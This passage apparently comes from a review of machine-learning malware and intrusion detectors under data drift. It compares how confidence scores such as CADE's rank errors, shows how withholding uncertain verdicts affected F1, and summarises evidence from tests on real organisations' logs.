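On Hypercube, the detector with the highest F1 did not have the lowest excess AURC. In a typical month, the 400 least confident predictions contained 17% to 31% of a detector's errors, compared with 12% for a random 400, so most errors never reached an analyst. CADE's distance score did particularly badly. Among the 1% of apps it ranked as most familiar, 16.8% of the verdicts were wrong, about twice the average error rate.

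Withholding uncertain verdicts could make the remaining ones worse. Each month, Herzog and colleagues set a confidence threshold that would have withheld 400 apps a month over the previous six months. For nine of the 16 combinations of detector and confidence score, F1 on the other apps fell because the threshold removed correct malware alarms faster than errors. The choice of score alone could reverse the effect. With identical predictions from Chen, Ding and Wagner's detector, F1 fell by 13.3 points when ordinary confidence determined which apps to withhold, but rose by 4.1 points when the pseudo-loss did. The pseudo-loss also withheld 16.2% of apps instead of the planned 11.7%, so part of its advantage required more work from analysts.

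### Evidence from live systems

AURORA and the network replays both use recorded data, with true labels available immediately on request. Tests on logs from real organisations come closer to live use. In the OWAD study, updated detectors raised far fewer false alarms on a Chinese power grid's logs than the old ones would have, and Zha and colleagues tested updates on several months of company traffic. Both studies show that updating can help on real data, but neither measured how often testing before deployment would have stopped a bad update. Sommer and Paxson pointed out in an early paper, cited by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, that companies rarely deployed machine-learning anomaly detectors despite extensive research.

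An operator could collect better evidence by keeping rejected detectors running in shadow mode and labelling a random sample of the flows on which they disagree with the deployed detector. The operator could then estimate how often the test rejects a better detector and, from the accepted detectors, how often it accepts a worse one.
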